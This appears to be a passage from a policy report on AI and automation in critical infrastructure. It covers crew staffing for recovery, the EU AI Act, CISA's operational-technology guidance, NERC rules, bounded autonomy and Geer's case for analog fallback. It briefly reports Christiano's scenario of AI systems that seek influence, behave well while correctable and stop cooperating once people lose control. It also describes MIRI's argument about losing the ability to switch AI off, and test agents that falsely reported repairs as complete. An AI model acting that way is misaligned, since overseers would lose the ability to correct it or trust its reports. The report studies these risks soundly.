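If 1,000 sites need restarting, each crew can restart two a day, and reserves last seven days, a country needs about 72 crews. With 200 crews, it recovers in two and a half days. If automation works so well that companies keep only 50, recovery takes ten days, three days longer than the reserves last. In a normal year, dropping below 72 crews causes no problems because the crews have little to do. Manual skills also fade with disuse, as Bainbridge found, so the restart rate per crew, *r*, probably falls along with the number of crews.

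This danger exists even if AI has no goals of its own. Christiano adds that training might produce systems that seek influence, behave well while people can still correct them, and stop cooperating once a catastrophe leaves people unable to control them. He also suspects that if companies fix small failures efficiently, they may get no warning from medium-sized failures before a large one.

One reader objected that the most influential AI systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to prevent it and to police each other. Another replied that some systems might still gain from a catastrophe, for example if they expected people to take back control without one. Another objection was that the scenario is too vague for readers to tell a recoverable shock from an unrecoverable one, or to know whether AI would need to control armies or basic infrastructure.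 Christiano thought it most likely that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

The complaint that Christiano's claim is vague is fair. In the failures at AT&T, AWS and CrowdStrike, recovery depended on people who still knew how the systems worked and could access them. A useful version of the claim would specify, for each kind of infrastructure, how many such people a country needs and how soon they must arrive. Utilities could estimate both from drills.

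### Whether people would switch the software off

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people will willingly hand control of infrastructure to AI and then be unable to take it back. MIRI campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, but the essay belongs to a series that gives its authors' views, not the institute's.

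The argument begins with two investment firms that use equally good AI to trade shares. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows the recommendations blindly. Once the AI reliably trades better than people, the second firm makes far more money because it can trade much more often. According to the essay, the same pressure to remove human checks will arise in every field.

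It then considers the reply that people could always switch the AI off. They physically could, but governments and companies that distrust each other would have to agree on an expensive step before the danger was obvious. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the nation's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead.

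Switching off the AI also becomes harder to justify as it becomes more useful, even if the evidence of danger stays the same. In the essay's example, a hospital saves 200 patients a week with AI and 100 without it, so removing the AI would lead to 100 more deaths a week. Suppose engineers suspect a flaw that has a 1% chance of killing 5,000 people across many hospitals, and fixing it requires switching off the AI for a week. The flaw's expected toll is 50 deaths. The shutdown would have been worthwhile when the AI saved only 20 extra patients a week in total, but it is no longer worthwhile when the AI saves 100.

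The argument about competition applies more to some kinds of infrastructure than to others. Robotaxi companies and cloud providers have rivals, but most cities have one water network and one electricity grid. A grid operator that checks its software's decisions doesn't lose customers to a reckless rival, although it may face pressure to cut costs. In Singapore, train lines with staff on board still operate alongside driverless ones.

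People also switch off important systems when someone has clear authority to do so. The FAA stopped departures across the United States within half an hour of the first unstable radar feeds, and AWS switched off its address automation worldwide after it failed. These are weaker counterexamples than they seem, because the failure was already obvious, the shutdown was limited, and people had another way to keep essential work going. The essay is about a danger that experts still dispute and an AI that no one can easily replace.

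Its hospital example also assumes that the staff's ability without AI stays fixed. If regular practice let them save 180 patients a week on their own, a week without AI would lead to 20 extra deaths instead of 100, and the shutdown would be worthwhile again. But practice costs money, and an organisation whose rivals skip it has a reason to skip it too, unless a regulator requires everyone to do it.

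## Rules that limit autonomy in critical infrastructure

Few binding rules limit how far software may run infrastructure without people. The European Union has the broadest one, but its duties for infrastructure don't apply until December 2027. Cybersecurity agencies in seven countries have published voluntary guidance. US grid regulators have recently paid more attention to AI data centres as electricity customers than to the use of AI to run the grid. These measures mostly rely on people being able to supervise the software and take over from it, and they do little to address the risk of one flaw affecting many sites at once.

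### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) summarises the Act's infrastructure provisions, which cover AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one whose failure could endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the service.

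Not all AI in these sectors counts as high-risk, as the law firm Lewis Silkin points out in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A program that keeps a reservoir from overflowing would probably qualify, while one that forecasts next week's demand for water probably would not. The Act also applies only to AI, so it would not have covered AT&T's switches, AWS's address automation or the voltage settings of Spanish power plants, which all followed rules that people had written.

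The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to document them, show that they are robust, monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. It does not ban full automation, but Article 14 requires designers to let people oversee the system while it is in use and stop it in a safe state with a button or similar control. The overseers need suitable competence, training and authority. Where appropriate, designers must also build in operating limits that the system cannot override.

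Built-in limits are probably the most useful of these measures because, like the protection system on a driverless metro, they don't depend on anyone's attention. A stop button is less useful for a service that has to keep running. If someone stops an AI system that is balancing a power grid, another controller has to take over immediately. Article 14 gives people the means to intervene, but it does not require the owner to keep enough staff to run the system by hand.

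The Act also regulates AI systems one at a time. If a thousand water companies installed the same approved controller, each with a trained supervisor, a flaw in the controller could still shut down all of them on the same day. Incident reports would help if the flaw appeared at a few sites first.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that date and postponed them to 2 December 2027, because the technical standards and the bodies that check compliance were not ready. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

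Systems already on the market before the deadline are generally exempt from the duties until their makers change the design significantly. The amendment clarifies which systems qualify for this exemption, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The exemption could last a long time in infrastructure, where operators may keep equipment for decades.

### Guidance for industrial control systems

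On 3 December 2025, nine agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) led the work. Operational technology means programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical things, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers.

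The agencies' firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They warn that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions by itself and can produce plausible but false information. They also warn that AI can make cascading failures more likely by coupling actions more tightly, which was also Perrow's concern about complex systems.

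For AI in general, the advice is to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the decision. Owners should also have failsafes that "revert to traditional automation or manual" control. The advice is voluntary, and the word "limit" lets owners decide how much AI control without a human in the loop is acceptable.

Other recommendations are more specific:

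- Check whether an established, simpler technology would do the job before choosing AI.
- Send data out of the control network to the AI system without giving it a permanent way back in.
- Train staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses.
- Ask suppliers whether the equipment can work without a connection to their cloud, and insist on being able to switch off its AI features.

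The second recommendation resembles the arrangement on Singapore's Circle Line, where the data scientists had records of the trains but no control over them. The fourth might have helped the robotaxis in Wuhan, if they stopped because they lost contact with Baidu's computers.

According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, companies typically use language models in their business departments, sometimes on data copied from the control system. They mostly use smaller predictive models closer to the machinery, for jobs such as detecting faults. Most companies can therefore follow the advice on safety decisions without changing what they do.

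Falling back to older controls works in an unforeseen event only if those controls still function and can handle it. The agencies suggest setting thresholds for switching a system off AI control when the AI's output becomes too poor. A threshold would catch clearly bad output, but an AI system that misinterprets a new situation may produce output that looks normal. The advice is also written for individual owners. If hundreds of sites returned to manual control in the same hour, they might all need the same supplier's engineers.

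### What US grid regulators require

In July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's reliability standards, ordered NERC to propose by 31 December binding rules for data centres and other large computing sites. The rules could make these customers directly accountable for reliability for the first time, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

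FERC's order covers AI data centres as users of electricity and does not settle whether AI may control the grid. It does address common-cause failure, because binding standards could change the similar settings that made Virginia's data centres disconnect from the grid at the same time.

NERC appears to have no standard specifically about AI in control rooms. An older rule limits autonomy indirectly by requiring the organisations that run the transmission grid to staff their control rooms with NERC-certified operators. Software could advise these operators or do much of their work, but a company could not legally replace them all.

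NERC has also joined SAFERai.power, a project led by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes plans for a free toolkit for judging whether a system is ready for use, and a shared list of AI failure modes, levels of autonomy and safeguards. The founding members include Microsoft and NVIDIA, which have a commercial interest in the spread of AI. The toolkit will help utilities compare products, but it is not a regulation.

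For now, grid operators' own caution may restrain AI more than any rule does, and that caution could change without any change in the law. *AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70% of grid operators used AI to plan and manage their equipment, but only 23% used it in daily operations. Operators preferred software that gives advice and were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions.

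State regulators are still finding out which AI systems utilities have installed. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) quotes an official who called these systems' possible failure or misconfiguration "a new risk category". The commission will use the reports to decide what further rules it needs.

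### Bounded autonomy

Sharma and Pursiainen, of UiT The Arctic University of Norway, propose "bounded autonomy", in which the role of people depends on the decision.

| Arrangement | What people do | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing in routine operation | Balancing electricity within milliseconds, stopping electrical failures from spreading |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and take over if necessary | Steady operation, predicting when equipment needs maintenance |
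| Human in the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| Human in command | Set the goals, the limits and the point at which people must step in | Crises and recovery from disasters |

Sharma and Pursiainen reason that AI can handle variation that resembles its training data, but a crisis often has no precedent there. They think people are better at interpreting an unfamiliar situation and deciding what matters most. But they also note that stress and too much information narrow people's attention and lead to more mistakes. They want simulator training and regular exercises as well.

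The scheme lets software make decisions that are routine or too fast for people, and leaves those with serious consequences to people. Some decisions, such as how to stop an electrical cascade, are both fast and serious. The table assigns that one to software, provided engineers have made it safe. Making it safe is most of the difficulty, as the automatic disconnections in Spain showed.

An infrastructure company would also have to switch between arrangements as an event developed, so a person or system must notice when a routine fault has become a crisis. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators failed to notice this for most of an hour. The AI agents in the Incident-Arena tests often declared a repair complete when it was not. Sharma and Pursiainen require a system to hand over control in time, but they give no test for recognising when a handover is needed.

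These rules also don't settle who is liable. People keep authority over strategic and high-consequence decisions and are politically and legally accountable for them in a crisis. But if an engineer approves a bad repair that the software recommended, the engineer, the utility and the supplier could blame one another. The FAA, L3Harris and router makers had a similar dispute in 2026, though no AI was involved.

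### Geer's case for analog controls

Supervised software still controls the work. In *A Rubicon*, a Hoover Institution essay, Geer argues that the most critical systems should remain operable without software or a network, through analog means such as hand-operated and electromechanical controls.

Geer, a computer security specialist, argues that risk comes from dependence. A hospital that depends on a power company also depends on everything the power company depends on, often without knowing it. He argues that software at different sites can usually fail for the same reason, while manual controls rarely do, so companies that replace manual controls with software connect risks that used to be separate. He compares a manual system to a firebreak, a strip of cleared land that a forest fire can't cross.

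He also thinks that success makes the problem worse. As engineers remove known risks, failures become rarer, so people conclude that the system is safe and depend on it more. The next failure then affects more of society. A good record could mislead the managers in the hundred-site example in the same way.

He argues that existing manual equipment is already paid for and fairly cheap to keep, but that a country that let it decay could never afford to rebuild it. He wants people to use it continuously so that they keep their skills.

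Geer thinks that spare copies of a component protect against random faults but not against attackers, who can exploit the same weakness in every copy. However, a single software fault can also disable every copy without an attacker. AT&T's duplicate processors and FirstEnergy's backup server failed soon after the originals because the same fault affected both. This makes Geer's case for using different mechanisms stronger than he claims.

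A single event can disable manual controls in many places at once too. A severe pandemic could keep crews at home across a country, and crews who can't telephone one another will struggle to coordinate a black start. Some infrastructure, such as AWS's address system, can't be run by hand at all, so AWS customers would need a second provider or a way to work without the cloud for a while.

Geer praised S.79, a bill Senator Angus King introduced in the US Senate in 2017, as exactly the kind of step needed. It did not become law in its original form, but Congress included a version in the defence authorisation act for 2020. That version set up a two-year pilot programme in which national laboratories would work with volunteer energy companies to find weaknesses in control systems and study defences, including analog devices. It did not require any company to install or keep them.

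### Faded skills, slow approval and cost

Article 14, the agencies' advice and bounded autonomy all rely on a supervisor who can act well after long periods of doing little. Bainbridge doubted in 1983 that people could do this. Accidents can still fall as supervisors become less capable, if the software improves enough. Suppose software makes ten dangerous mistakes a year and its supervisor stops eight of them. A better version makes one a year, but the supervisor, now out of practice, has only a 30% chance of stopping it. Accidents fall from two a year to 0.7. But if the new version fails in an unfamiliar way at many sites, the supervisors will stop far fewer of the mistakes than they once would have.

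Human approval is useless in the fastest events. NERC has reported large customers changing their demand within seconds, which leaves little or no time to respond. A rule requiring a person to approve every action would have to exempt such events, so safety during them depends on settings that engineers chose beforehand.

In slower events, the number of requests matters more than the speed of each answer. Five supervisors who each need three minutes to check a proposed action can handle 100 an hour, which is enough if they normally receive 20. But if a shared flaw makes 300 sites request approval at once, checking them all takes three hours, even if no other requests arrive. If the supervisors have to finish in half an hour, they can spend only 30 seconds on each request, and their approval becomes little more than a formality. Waymo's remote assistance had this problem in San Francisco.

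Manual fallback is also expensive, and Geer concedes that no balance sheet will ever justify keeping human skills. If crews cost a utility $5 million a year and would save $500 million in a disaster, they pay for themselves only if such disasters happen more than once a century. The utility can't tell from its own records whether disasters are that frequent, and much of the saving would go to its customers.

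Practice is the usual remedy for fading skills. Geer cites a 2013 *Aviation Week* editorial that called for airline pilots to hand-fly a minimum number of take-offs and landings every six months. The agencies argue that people who take part in routine decisions stay trained for emergencies. These ideas are reasonable, but Geer and the agencies give no measurements of how much practice improves performance in a real emergency. Sharma and Pursiainen give none for exercises.

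Drills are more clearly useful for testing equipment than for preparing people for a fault that nobody has imagined. Several black starts failed in Spain in 2025, and realistic tests might have revealed some of the faults beforehand. Infrequent drills also miss many staff. If a fifth of a utility's staff leave each year and the utility holds a drill every three years, nearly half of the people on duty just before each drill will never have taken part in one.

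Regulators can enforce staffing rules more easily because an inspector can count staff or time their responses. California, for example, gave robotaxi companies 30 seconds to answer emergency services. But a company could have met a staffing rule based on ordinary demand and still had too few staff for the San Francisco blackout. To be useful in a large failure, the rule would have to specify how many sites the staff must be able to help at once.

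### Dependence on one supplier

Neither the AI Act nor the agencies' advice limits how much of a country's infrastructure may run on one supplier's software or one AI model. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act comes closer by requiring banks to assess the risk of relying too heavily on one technology supplier, but it sets no maximum share.

Geer wants to go further. Competition law can stop one company from monopolising a market, and he thinks no technology should have a monopoly either. He defines a single technology so broadly that even a shared internet standard can count. A regulator would need a narrower definition, but a limit that applied only to companies would miss two suppliers that built their products on the same AI model.

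Regulators would first have to know which AI products each utility uses. In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator to investigate utilities' AI systems, including their level of human oversight and their outside suppliers, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). If many states collected this information in the same form, they could see how many utilities a flaw in one product would affect.

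The N-1 rule requires a power grid to withstand the loss of any single element. Regulators could use it as a model for limiting how much one program controls, by treating all the equipment that runs the same control software as a single element. If a grid could survive the sudden loss of 3,000 MW, no program could control power stations producing more than that in total. A supplier whose software ran 12,000 MW of power stations would have to divide them among at least four different programs or give up some of the business.

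Such a limit would reduce the largest failure a flaw in one program could cause. It would protect less well against mistakes that several programs share, like those in Knight and Leveson's experiment. It would also cost more, because engineers would have to maintain and secure four programs instead of one. Each program would have its own faults and run at fewer sites where those faults could be discovered, so small failures might become more common.
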